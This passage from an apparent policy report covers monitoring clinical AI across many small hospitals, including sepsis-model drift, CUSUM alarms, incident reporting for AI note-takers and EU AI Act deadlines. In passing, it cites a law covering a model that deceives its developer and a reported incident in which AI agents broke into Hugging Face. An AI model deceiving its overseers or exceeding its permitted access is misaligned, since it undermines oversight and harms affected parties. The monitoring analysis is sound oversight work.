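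Much of that fall reflects a drop in the share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died, not a decline in the algorithm's ability to find high-risk veterans. That share fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, mostly between the scores of 2018 and those of 2019. Since the algorithm always flags about a tenth of patients, more of that tenth had to be false positives. With the 2016 sensitivity and false positive rate, the lower share alone would have reduced positive predictive value to about 15 percent. Sensitivity hardly changed over the whole period. The false positives could still waste staff time, but the remedy might be to flag fewer veterans rather than build a new model.

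Input drift didn't explain the fall either. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, hospital stays and several laboratory results. But when the researchers rebuilt the algorithm without the inputs they suspected, performance drifted just as much. An alert that inputs have shifted is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### When the outcome is late or missing

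The veterans' algorithm predicts what will happen within 90 days, so nobody can fully score a December prediction until March. A service should calculate accuracy only for patients whose prediction period has ended. If it includes more recent patients, it will count some correct warnings as false alarms because the predicted event hasn't happened yet.

In the meantime, the service can estimate sensitivity from the tool's own predictions:

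Estimated sensitivity = predicted risks of flagged patients ÷ predicted risks of all patients

If the risks of the flagged patients add up to 9 and those of all patients add up to 12, the estimate is 75 percent. The method assumes that the predicted risks are still correct, but drift can make them wrong. It can show the effect of a change in the mix of patients, but the estimate will be wrong if the tool has started to underestimate the risk of a certain type of infection.

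A second model can provide a more independent check. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) recommends checking commercial AI that reads medical scans by running several other models on the same scan. The more they disagree with the commercial product, the less a radiologist should trust its answer. Hospitals could do something similar for sepsis, since the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied kept Epic's first model running silently in the background while using the second. But two models can make the same mistake, especially if they use the same faulty laboratory feed.

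Where the records don't contain a reliable outcome, somebody has to read charts. Suppose the hospital admits 600 patients a year and the tool flags 60 of them, including 18 of the 24 with sepsis. A nurse reads all 60 flagged charts and a random 90 of the other 540. Those 90 charts should contain about one of the six missed cases. Because the nurse read one in six of the unflagged charts, the service would multiply the number of missed cases found by six to estimate the total missed.

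But the sample could easily contain no missed cases or two. The service would estimate sensitivity at 100 percent with none and 60 percent with two, when the true figure is 75 percent. The chance of finding no missed case is about one in three. Chart review therefore works much better when the service combines samples from many hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which treats each check for drift as a formal statistical test, lists the scarcity of known outcomes among the problems still to solve.

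### When an alert changes the outcome

An alert that helps doctors prevent sepsis can make the tool seem less accurate. Suppose doctors respond to the 18 correct alerts so quickly that six of those patients never become sick enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records now show 18 cases, of which the tool flagged 12. Measured sensitivity falls from 75 to 67 percent and positive predictive value from 30 to 20 percent, although the tool works as well as before.

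Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that depends partly on whether staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert encourages them to do both. A patient whose organs were failing for another reason could then count as a sepsis case that the tool predicted correctly. Staff may also look less carefully for sepsis in patients without an alert, so some cases that the tool missed never enter the records.

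Wong and colleagues tested part of this problem by ignoring any score after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The probability that the model ranked a sepsis patient above a patient without sepsis fell only slightly, from between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four sites to between 0.80 and 0.90. This suggests that the scores reflected more than what doctors already suspected. But alerts were live during the study, so some of those first orders may have been responses to an alert. Sepsis rates changed little after the launch, so either the alerts affected few outcomes or the two kinds of distortion roughly canceled out.

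The log of user actions lets the service examine separately the patients who were treated soon after an alert, but it still can't know what would have happened to them without treatment. The cleanest way to find out is to withhold some alerts at random, but few doctors would accept that for sepsis. If hospitals join the shared service in stages, a better option is available. Each new hospital could run the tool silently for its first few months, which would show how the tool performs when nobody acts on its scores.

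### Forty hospitals or one

Pooling can make up for the small number of cases at each hospital. Suppose the tool's normal sensitivity is 80 percent and the service wants to notice a fall. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the approximate number of true cases it needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, n is 137. The table assumes two sepsis cases a month at each hospital.

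| What happens | Which data the service uses | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% everywhere | One hospital | 137 | 5.7 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% everywhere | All 40 hospitals | 137 | 1.7 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% at one hospital | All 40 hospitals | About 12,700 | 13 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% at one hospital | That hospital | About 9 | 4.5 months |

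With pooled data, the service can detect a faulty update that affects all 40 hospitals in weeks instead of years. But pooling hides a severe failure at a single hospital, because a 40-point drop there lowers the pooled figure only from 80 to 79 percent. The service therefore has to check each hospital's figure as well as the pooled one.

The formula is only approximate for very small numbers. An exact calculation gives 12 cases instead of 9, and collecting 12 would take six months. That is a long time for a hospital to use a tool that misses most of its sepsis patients, so the hospital would also depend on staff to report missed cases.

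The service doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of cases. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used to control quality, adds up the evidence after each one:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + w)

To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 40 percent, the service sets w to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or +1.10, when the tool misses a case, and to ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8), or −0.69, when it catches one. If the alarm is set at a total of 3, three misses in a row trigger it. The alarm comes about seven cases after such a fall, on average. While sensitivity is still 80 percent, a false alarm comes about once every 100 cases.

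At that rate, one hospital would have a false alarm every four years, but the service would have nearly ten a year because its 40 hospitals have 960 cases a year between them. A higher limit would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the real ones.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared pooled and separate monitoring in a simulation. They used the outputs of a model that predicts from breast scans whether a tumor will disappear after chemotherapy, and treated the four sources of the scans as four hospitals. They then planted changes in the outputs and checked which batches of patients each method flagged. The F1 score in the table combines the share of changed batches that a method caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

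| Method | Changed batches caught | Unchanged batches left alone | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all hospitals | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |
| One monitor per hospital, each with its own baseline | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| One monitor per hospital, with a shared baseline | 90% | 65% | 0.72 |
| One monitor per hospital, with a shared baseline that adapts | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |

Separate monitors caught far more of the changes but raised more false alarms. With the best method, 14 percent of unchanged batches set off an alarm, so 40 hospitals each sending one batch a month would produce five or six false alarms a month. The results also varied widely between runs, and the smallest "hospital" had only 18 patients in the test data. The planted changes affected the pattern of outputs, so the simulation doesn't show how well any method detects a tool that has become less accurate.

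The adaptive method would suit a hospital that has just joined, because it has no history of its own:

Baseline = λ × (pattern at all hospitals) + (1 − λ) × (pattern at this hospital)

The weight λ starts high and falls as the hospital's own data builds up. The method stops adapting while an alarm is on, but a decline too slow to trigger an alarm could become part of the baseline.

### From an alarm to a decision

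An alarm needs a limit and a response that everyone agreed on beforehand. In an example from *AEGIS*, a framework for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, clinicians review a sepsis model if its sensitivity on a fixed test set falls below 66 percent, and the model is rejected if it falls below 65 percent. Such narrow limits might suit a test set of 4,067 patients. At a hospital with 24 cases a year, one missed patient changes sensitivity by four points, so under the same limits a single missed case could lead the hospital to drop the model.

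For the 20-bed hospital, an analyst at the service would first check whether the scores and laboratory results were arriving correctly, then look for a recent update, and then count how many other hospitals had the same alarm. Rafael-Palou and colleagues measure severity by the share of sites with an alarm at the same time. If performance falls at 30 of 40 hospitals in the week after an update, the analyst should call the vendor and warn the other ten. If it falls at only one, the cause is probably local, and the analyst should call that hospital.

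The hospital's clinical lead would then read the charts of the missed patients. The cause might be a new laboratory analyzer, a change in how nurses record vital signs, or chance. Depending on the cause, the hospital could repair the feed, lower the alert threshold, ask the vendor to retune the model, or stop using it. The service can recommend any of these, but the plan has to name the person at the hospital who decides, or the hospital may not act on the alarm.

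### Sending records or sending counts

Hospitals could send their records to a central database, or they could do the calculations themselves and send only the results. For many measures, both methods give the same answer. For example, each hospital can send four counts a month for each version of the tool: sepsis patients flagged, sepsis patients missed, other patients flagged, and other patients not flagged. The service adds them up and gets the same pooled sensitivity as it would from the full records. Percentages alone would not be enough, because averaging them would give a hospital with two sepsis cases as much weight as one with fifty.

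Hospitals can also send the number of patients in each score range, which is enough to calculate the PSI and estimate how well the tool ranks patients. Wong and colleagues similarly analyzed each health system separately, without sharing patient data between them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that joint monitoring of language models would likewise need standard logs but no sharing of data or models.

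A service that collects only counts can answer only the questions it thought of beforehand. Kolla and colleagues could recalculate old scores, examine each input, and rebuild the algorithm without some of the inputs, because the Veterans Health Administration keeps its patients' records in one national database. But central records don't guarantee that anyone looks at them in time. The drift that Kolla and colleagues studied had occurred by 2021, and they published their findings in 2025.

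*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial of local calculation. The researchers installed monitoring software at two large groups of National Health Service hospitals. The software processed 898 past chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other with two commercial AI products, and sent only summaries to a central dashboard, where results appeared after an average of 20 seconds. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the software.

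The trial showed that the arrangement can work technically, but not that it detects failing tools. The trial had no ground truth and tracked changes in the images, in the AI's findings and in how often human readers agreed with those findings. The software flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, mostly because of problems such as poor positioning, but the researchers had set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of images regardless of quality, so the number of flags is not evidence of drift.

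The researchers also ran CUSUM charts for each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to see whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Four charts signaled a change. They had set each chart to give a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, so 80 such charts would produce four false alarms on average. Without ground truth, nobody can tell which of the four signals were real.

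Agreement between readers and the AI rose over ten sessions at one site and stayed level at the other. The rise could mean that the readers were relying too much on the AI, or that they had learned when to trust it.

The software deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so they could analyze the images and the AI's findings at only one of the two sites. If hospitals send the service only summaries, only the hospitals have the detailed records. They should therefore keep those records for at least a year, so that the service can ask for a new calculation when an alarm goes off. The software at each hospital also needs maintenance, which is a strong reason for small hospitals to let the organization that hosts their EHR run it.

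### Grading the service

The service also needs to be monitored, because if it reports no problems for a year, its clients can't tell whether the tools worked well or the service missed their failures. An outside body could find out by planting faults, as Rafael-Palou and colleagues did in their simulation. To avoid affecting any patient's care, it would alter only a copy of a hospital's data. It would do this before the copy reached the analysts, without telling them. The targets below follow from the calculations above and assume 40 hospitals with two cases a month each.

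| Planted fault | Reasonable time to detect it |
|---|---|
| Scores from one hospital stop arriving | One day |
| A laboratory changes its units, so lactate values become nine times larger | One week |
| An update lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70% at every hospital | Two months, plus the wait for outcomes |
| Sensitivity at one hospital falls from 80% to 40% | Six months, plus the wait for outcomes |

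The body should publish both the share of faults the service never found and the typical time it took to find the others. A service that caught the easy faults quickly and missed the rest would score well on average detection time alone. The body should also report results for the smallest hospitals separately, because a service could do well overall while failing the clients that need it most.

Detection times mean little without the number of false alarms, since a service that raised an alarm every day would detect every fault immediately. The fairest measure is false alarms per hospital per year. One CUSUM chart like the one above produces about 0.24 a year, so four would produce about one a year at each hospital. Analysts can dismiss some of these before calling the hospital, so the grade should count only the false-alarm calls that hospitals receive, because a nurse who has taken several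 may not act on the next call.

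## How incidents would be detected and reported across sites

A patient at the 20-bed hospital mentions during a visit that penicillin once gave her hives. The AI note-taker drafts "no penicillin allergy," and the doctor signs the note at the end of a long day. Three weeks later another doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The town's pharmacist, who has known the patient for years, refuses to fill the prescription and calls the clinic.

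This hypothetical event is a near miss because the patient narrowly escaped harm. A service that monitors accuracy and drift would not detect it, since no score was wrong and no data feed failed. The service would learn of the error only if someone reported it.

### Why statistics are not enough

Serious errors can be too rare for one hospital to see a pattern. Suppose an AI note-taker writes 10,000 notes a year at one hospital and makes a serious error in one of every 5,000, or two a year. If staff notice and report one error in ten, the hospital files one report every five years and will probably treat it as a fluke. Forty such hospitals would file eight reports a year, enough for someone to start comparing.

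The errors also vary too much for a service to design a statistic for each one in advance. The next one might be a wrong dose, a sentence from another patient's visit, or a wrong enrollment deadline that a school chatbot gives to parents.

People often notice such problems before any software does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The share is presumably higher in a small hospital, which has far less automated monitoring than a large cloud service.

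### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions of "incident" that laws and public databases use. They differ most on events that could have caused harm but didn't.

| Definition | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
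| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four types of event involving the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Only one type, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |

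Only the AI Incident Database's definition would cover the penicillin error. If the patient had taken the drug and nearly died, the OECD and EU definitions would probably cover it too, but California's still would not.

A service for small deployers has good reason to collect reports of near misses, because they are more common than injuries and staff have less to fear from reporting them. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect these reports, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Collecting them would mean more work for the people who write and read the reports. A sensible compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and make near-miss reports voluntary.

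The service would also need a rule for counting incidents. If one faulty update puts the same error into notes at 12 hospitals, the service could record one incident or 12. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Recording 12 events under one shared fault would preserve both the number of hospitals affected and the common cause.

Responsibility for finding incidents is just as unsettled. Laws and standards mostly assign it to the organizations that develop or deploy a system, but each sees only part of what happens. Public databases and regulators cover the whole field, but they rely heavily on press reports and public disclosures. A shared service could fill this gap by collecting reports from many hospitals that use the same product.

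### From a phone call to a fix

Someone first has to notice that AI was involved, and in the penicillin case that might easily not happen. The clinic could correct the patient's chart, thank the pharmacist, and assume the doctor made the mistake because the doctor signed the note. Labeling AI-drafted text in the record would help, as would adding a question to the hospital's existing incident form about whether any software had drafted, scored or recommended something. The service could also ask about odd events in regular calls, much as extension center staff kept in touch with their clients.

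Next, someone has to record what happened. A nurse with a full waiting room won't complete a long form, and some proposed forms ask for technical documents that staff at a small hospital have never seen. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that a first report ask only which system was involved, how staff were using it, the type and approximate amount of harm, and what might have caused it. The reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and an identification number links later reports to the first. The easiest arrangement for a small hospital would be to phone the service, whose staff would fill in the form.

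The call should also prompt an instruction to save the evidence. If the note-taker deletes recordings after two weeks, the hospital can no longer prove what the patient said. It may still have the AI's draft, which would show whether the error was already there or the doctor introduced it while editing.

The service then sorts the report by severity. It should consider what could have happened as well as what did, because other towns cannot rely on a pharmacist's memory to catch the same error. An allergic reaction to penicillin can kill, so the service should treat this near miss more urgently than a misspelled name in a hundred charts.

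A shared service adds the most by linking reports from different sites. An analyst would look for other reports with the same product, version and type of error. If 40 hospitals together usually send eight reports of allergy errors a year, two in the same week would happen by chance about once every two years, and three about once every 35 years. Three reports in the week after an update are therefore strong evidence of a new fault, even if each hospital has seen only one. The comparison fails if one hospital calls the problem an allergy error, another calls it a documentation error and a third doesn't name the product, so the service's staff should assign the categories.

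To investigate an incident, the service needs to know what the AI received, what it produced, what the doctor changed, and whether anyone had recently altered the software. The note-taker's seller has some of this information, and the company that built the underlying language model may have the rest. A 20-bed hospital has little power to make either company answer. An analyst who represents 40 customers has more, but the extension centers found that vendors often refused to discuss support with anyone except the client. Hospitals should therefore use their contracts to authorize the service to ask questions on their behalf.

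The analyst can also test the suspected fault directly. Actors could record 200 short conversations that mention allergies, and the analyst could run them through the current and previous versions of the note-taker. If the current version gets 12 allergies wrong and the previous version gets only 1 wrong, the update is almost certainly the cause. This test needs no patient data, but the seller would have to keep the old version available.

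Warning other users requires a current list of which hospitals use which product. Few small deployers keep one, and it would miss the free tools that staff adopt on their own. An urgent warning should go by telephone to a named clinician who will act on it, because an email to the person who looks after the computers and phones may sit unread for days.

When the seller announces a fix, the service should repeat its 200 conversations on the new version. It can't rely on an absence of new reports, because at eight reports a year, about half of all months have none anyway. Fixing the software also doesn't correct the notes it has already written. Each hospital needs the dates when the faulty version was running so staff can check the allergies recorded in that period, and a small hospital will need help with the search.

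### What public databases miss

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor scans reputable news media for reports of harm, while the other two also accept submissions from the public. These collections can show that a type of failure is possible, and researchers have used them to study recurring harms and how organizations respond.

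Newspapers are unlikely to report the pharmacist's call. Databases built from press reports probably overrepresent famous products and dramatic harms, and miss errors that staff catch quietly. They also depend on reporters knowing that AI was involved, which even the clinic may not know. Some entries are unconfirmed allegations.

Their totals can't show which products are most dangerous or whether AI is becoming safer. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit more reports, so its count could rise even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The count may also rise only because more people are using AI. To calculate a rate, a service needs a denominator, such as the number of notes each product drafted. The hypothetical figures below show how much the denominator matters.

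| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious errors | 30 | 6 |
| Notes drafted | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 notes | 1 | 3 |
| Share of errors that staff report | 5% | 30% |
| Actual errors per 100,000 notes | 20 | 10 |

Product A makes more errors per note than product B. It also has more reports in total, but fewer per note, because its users report so few of its errors. A service can get the number of notes from the seller or the hospital. Finding the share of errors that go unreported is harder, and usually requires someone to check a random sample of notes.

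Counting every error as an injury can greatly overstate the harm, even when the error count is accurate. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026), in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, re-examine an outside test of Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 hospital stays with sepsis, but in 1,030 of them the patient still received antibiotics in time. To estimate the actual harm, Lipskiy and Flowerday would link each site's records of which model version was running, and when, to patient outcomes.

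### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most extensive duties, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include AI that scores exams, some systems that control access to public services, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system as the developer instructs. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. Article 72 requires the developer to keep collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance after selling it.

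Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other cases. For AI that is a medical device, injuries are reported through the separate system for devices, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

Most of the arrangements for detecting and reporting incidents across sites are not yet working. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

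| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Starts December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as exam scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Formally applies since August 2, 2026, but probably has no practical effect yet |
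| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The Omnibus delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but it left Articles 72 and 73 on their original timetable. Developers therefore have a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems before the law classifies any system as high-risk. The most natural reading is that reporting will begin when classification does. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk rules.

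According to the preamble to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards were missing and national authorities were not yet in place. The preamble also explains that a developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A diagnostic tool that reaches its first hospital in July 2028 could therefore be sold to hundreds more without meeting the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, and this requirement should eventually cover systems in many city offices and public schools.

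Guidance for developers is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how Article 73 reports should work alongside other reporting systems. A voluntary template for the monitoring plans under Article 72 is due by September 2, 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that it may not cover future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

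The California and New York laws do little for a small hospital. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Neither law requires a hospital or school to report anything, and neither covers a missed case of sepsis or a wrong allergy in a chart. Reporting to a shared service would be voluntary for the 20-bed hospital unless another law or a contract required it.

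### What HITECH left undone

The HITECH Act paid doctors to adopt electronic records without creating a national system for reporting the harm those records might cause. In February 2010, Jeffrey Shuren of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a federal advisory group that the agency had received 260 reports of health IT malfunctions over the previous two years, including 44 injuries and six deaths. The reports were voluntary because the FDA was not enforcing its medical device rules on health records software, and Shuren warned that they might reflect only a small share of the problems.

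In *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the government, recommended requiring vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions. Doctors and hospitals would report voluntarily and in confidence, and an independent federal body would investigate. The report also warned that some vendors' contracts discouraged customers from sharing information about faults.

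In April 2014 the FDA and two other federal agencies proposed something much weaker, a national Health IT Safety Center, which the office that ran the extension centers would set up. Under a 2015 plan, the center would bring organizations together, study evidence and spread good practice, but it would have no power to investigate incidents or regulate vendors. Congress never funded the center, and it never opened.

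The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 filled part of the gap, though it did not create a national investigator. It barred vendors of certified records software from silencing customers who wanted to discuss safety problems, and it let software developers take part in confidential safety reporting.

The extension centers could have helped, because their staff heard about faulty products directly from users, but no national safety body existed to collect what they learned. A monitoring service for AI could avoid this omission at little expense by making incident reporting part of its staff's job from the start.

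### How much reporting systems catch

Hospitals already have incident reporting systems, but these miss most harm. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospital staff had reported only 14 percent of the harmful events that reviewers found in Medicare patients' records. In most of the other cases, staff had not recognized the event as something to report.

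Vaccine safety reporting shows that an incomplete system can still be useful. Since 1990, the United States has collected reports of health problems after vaccination in a national database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, to which anyone can submit a report. Rosenthal and Chen (1995) estimated that the national reporting systems had captured 72 percent of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but fewer than 1 percent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. People are much more likely to report rare, frightening problems than common, mild ones.

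In July 1999, health officials recommended suspending use of RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, after the database had received only 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. While the vaccine was suspended, officials investigated. Studies that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk and, because they had denominators, could also estimate its rate. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

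AI incidents will be harder to catch. A parent knows that a baby had a vaccine last week, and the clinic's records show the batch number. But a patient may not know that AI drafted a note, and the chart may not show which version was used. The bowel obstruction was a distinctive diagnosis, whereas a wrong allergy looks like any other clerical mistake. The service should therefore use reports to find faults, not to rank hospitals. A hospital that sends many reports may have the most attentive staff, and it will stop sending them if they lower its score.

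### Treating failures like outbreaks

Lipskiy and Flowerday propose that health systems prepare for failures of widely used medical AI much as public health agencies prepare for outbreaks. They mainly argue that many hospitals share the same software, so one fault can affect them all while each sees only part of the problem.

One of their two cases is a model that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.931 on images from the two hospital systems where it had trained, but only 0.815 at a third. The model had partly learned to recognize which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of images from one training hospital and 1.2 percent from the other, so ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. Either hospital could have tested the model on its own patients without discovering how much worse it would perform elsewhere.

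Lipskiy and Flowerday propose a system with three sources of information. Hospitals would send routine performance figures, as they would to a monitoring service. Clinicians' complaints, vendors' notices and incident reports would reveal problems that don't show up in those figures. A few "sentinel" hospitals would review cases in more depth. They want these hospitals to have different patients and resources. This is essential because reviews at a university hospital would not show how a tool fails where nobody has time to check it.

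They also want hospitals to agree in advance on what should trigger an audit, a pause or a return to an earlier version, but they don't suggest any numbers. A service for 40 hospitals might start with these thresholds.

| What the service has received | What it does |
|---|---|
| One near miss | Has the hospital save the evidence, and searches for similar reports |
| Serious harm in which AI may have played a part | Calls the hospital and the developer the same day |
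| Two similar reports in a week about the same version | Asks every hospital using that version to check for the same error |
| Three similar reports in a week about the same version | Warns every user, even if nobody knows the cause |
| A death, or serious harm at two hospitals, with AI a likely cause | Advises every user to stop using the affected function |

When two reports meet the threshold, the service should only ask questions. One type of error produces a pair of reports by chance about once every two years, so a service that tracked 50 equally common types would see about 28 such pairs a year. If it issued a public warning for each pair, hospitals would soon ignore the warnings.

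Lipskiy and Flowerday acknowledge that the comparison with disease has limits. AI faults don't spread from person to person, and a vendor may be able to undo a bad update everywhere in a day. But undoing an update requires the vendor's cooperation, and switching off a tool requires staff who can still work without it. A doctor can go back to typing notes, while a hospital that has stopped training nurses to screen for sepsis would have a harder time doing without its screening tool.

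The evidence also supports only part of the proposal. In both cases, researchers discovered the problem by comparing a model's output with patients' diagnoses, not by collecting incident reports. The cases are a good argument for monitoring across hospitals, but they don't show that an outbreak-style reporting network would have found either problem sooner. Lipskiy and Flowerday leave the network's cost and legal basis to future work.

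### Who should see the reports

The doctor who signed the penicillin note has a reason not to report it, because doing so would mean admitting to missing a dangerous error. If the patient had been injured, her lawyer might also ask to see the report. A small hospital may fear losing patients in a town where everybody would hear about the error.

The United States already has a law that reduces the fear of reporting incidents in health care. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets health care providers send reports to patient safety organizations, which are government-listed bodies that collect and analyze them. The law makes these reports confidential and generally keeps them out of lawsuits. It does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still obtain it. A monitoring service could become a patient safety organization or work with one. The law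 does not offer equivalent protection to schools and city offices, which would need it from a contract or a new statute.

If the service keeps reports confidential and tells only its members about the allergy fault, a clinic outside the network will keep using the same version. The seller also has less reason to fix a problem that customers can't read about. Sidhu and colleagues note that public incident databases put pressure on developers to maintain high standards, and a confidential system loses much of that pressure.

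Publishing every report in full could mislead the public and expose the hospitals involved. The national vaccine database is open to the public, and people have repeatedly presented its unverified reports of deaths as deaths that vaccines caused. People could misread raw AI reports in the same way, and products would look worse if their users reported problems more carefully. Removing a hospital's name may not protect it either. If a report describes a 20-bed hospital 40 miles from the next one, many people in the county could identify it.

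The two aims conflict less if the service separates information about people from information about the product. Other hospitals need to know the product, the version, the error and what to do about it, but rarely which doctor signed the note or where. The service can keep the original report confidential and publish a warning about the fault, marked as unconfirmed until the tests are finished. If a product has only one user in the region, the warning should leave out the location and the date.

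This arrangement still needs an exception for serious harm, because a regulator can't act on deaths it never hears about. Where the law requires a report, the hospital or developer should send one separately, and the service should help the hospital write it. But the service should not be the regulator. Federal rules bar bodies that regulate health care providers from becoming patient safety organizations, since few doctors would confide in an organization that could penalize them. A warning based on three reports could be wrong, so the service could give the seller two working days to respond before publishing it, or a few hours if patients are in immediate danger, but the seller should not be able to block it.

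## What a regional service can see of a general-purpose model

A later diagnosis shows whether the sepsis tool's score was right. The note-taker produces a page of text, and two good notes of the same visit may not share a sentence. The note-taker also runs on a general-purpose model that another company owns and can change without telling the hospital. A regional service therefore has less information about the note-taker than about the sepsis tool, and companies outside the region hold much of the missing information.

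### Why these systems are harder to monitor

Someone has to decide what a good note or summary contains before anyone can score one. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues) describes a data science team that worked with social workers at a safety-net hospital on a tool that summarizes patients' social needs. The hardest part was specifying what information the summary should include, because the social workers who knew had little time to explain. A monitoring service would have the same difficulty with each new use. Its analysts could count how often summaries omit a patient's housing problem, but they would need the people who use the summaries to tell them whether that information belongs there.

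Deployers often can't tell which version they are using. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial note-takers. They could not get a version identifier from any of them, so they could only record when each product wrote its notes.

Even clinics using the same version may get different results. The seller adds its own instructions to the model, each clinic chooses a template, and some doctors ask for shorter notes. One of the three products often left out the diagnosis the doctor stated aloud, which the researchers attribute to its note format. A test of the underlying model would not reveal such a fault, because it comes from the product.

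Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that staff who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to a chatbot on a personal account. Neither the clinic nor a regional service receives logs of this use, but an anonymous staff survey would at least show how common it is.

AI agents add another difficulty because they act as well as write. A bad draft does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent that reschedules appointments can cancel a patient's scan before anyone reviews the change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a general-purpose model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems connected to it. The service would need to know which model each agent uses and what the agent has permission to change. Scheduling agents are easier to check than note-takers in one respect, because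 an appointment either exists or doesn't. A program can compare the agent's log with the clinic's calendar every night, provided the log separates the agent's actions from those of staff. Rao and colleagues report that standard identifiers for agents are still immature.

### Three kinds of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that monitoring needs into three kinds. The paper was written for national governments, but its categories also show what a regional service could expect to get. The table applies them to the note-taker.

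| Kind of information | Example | Who holds it | What a regional service could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which products run on the model, and how much each region uses it | The developer, or the company that hosts the model | Little directly, but each seller can say which model it uses |
| Application usage | Recordings, drafts and doctors' edits | The product seller, and partly the clinic | Samples, if contracts and privacy law allow |
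| Impact and incidents | A patient receives the wrong drug | The clinic, the patient, the pharmacist | Most of what people notice and report |

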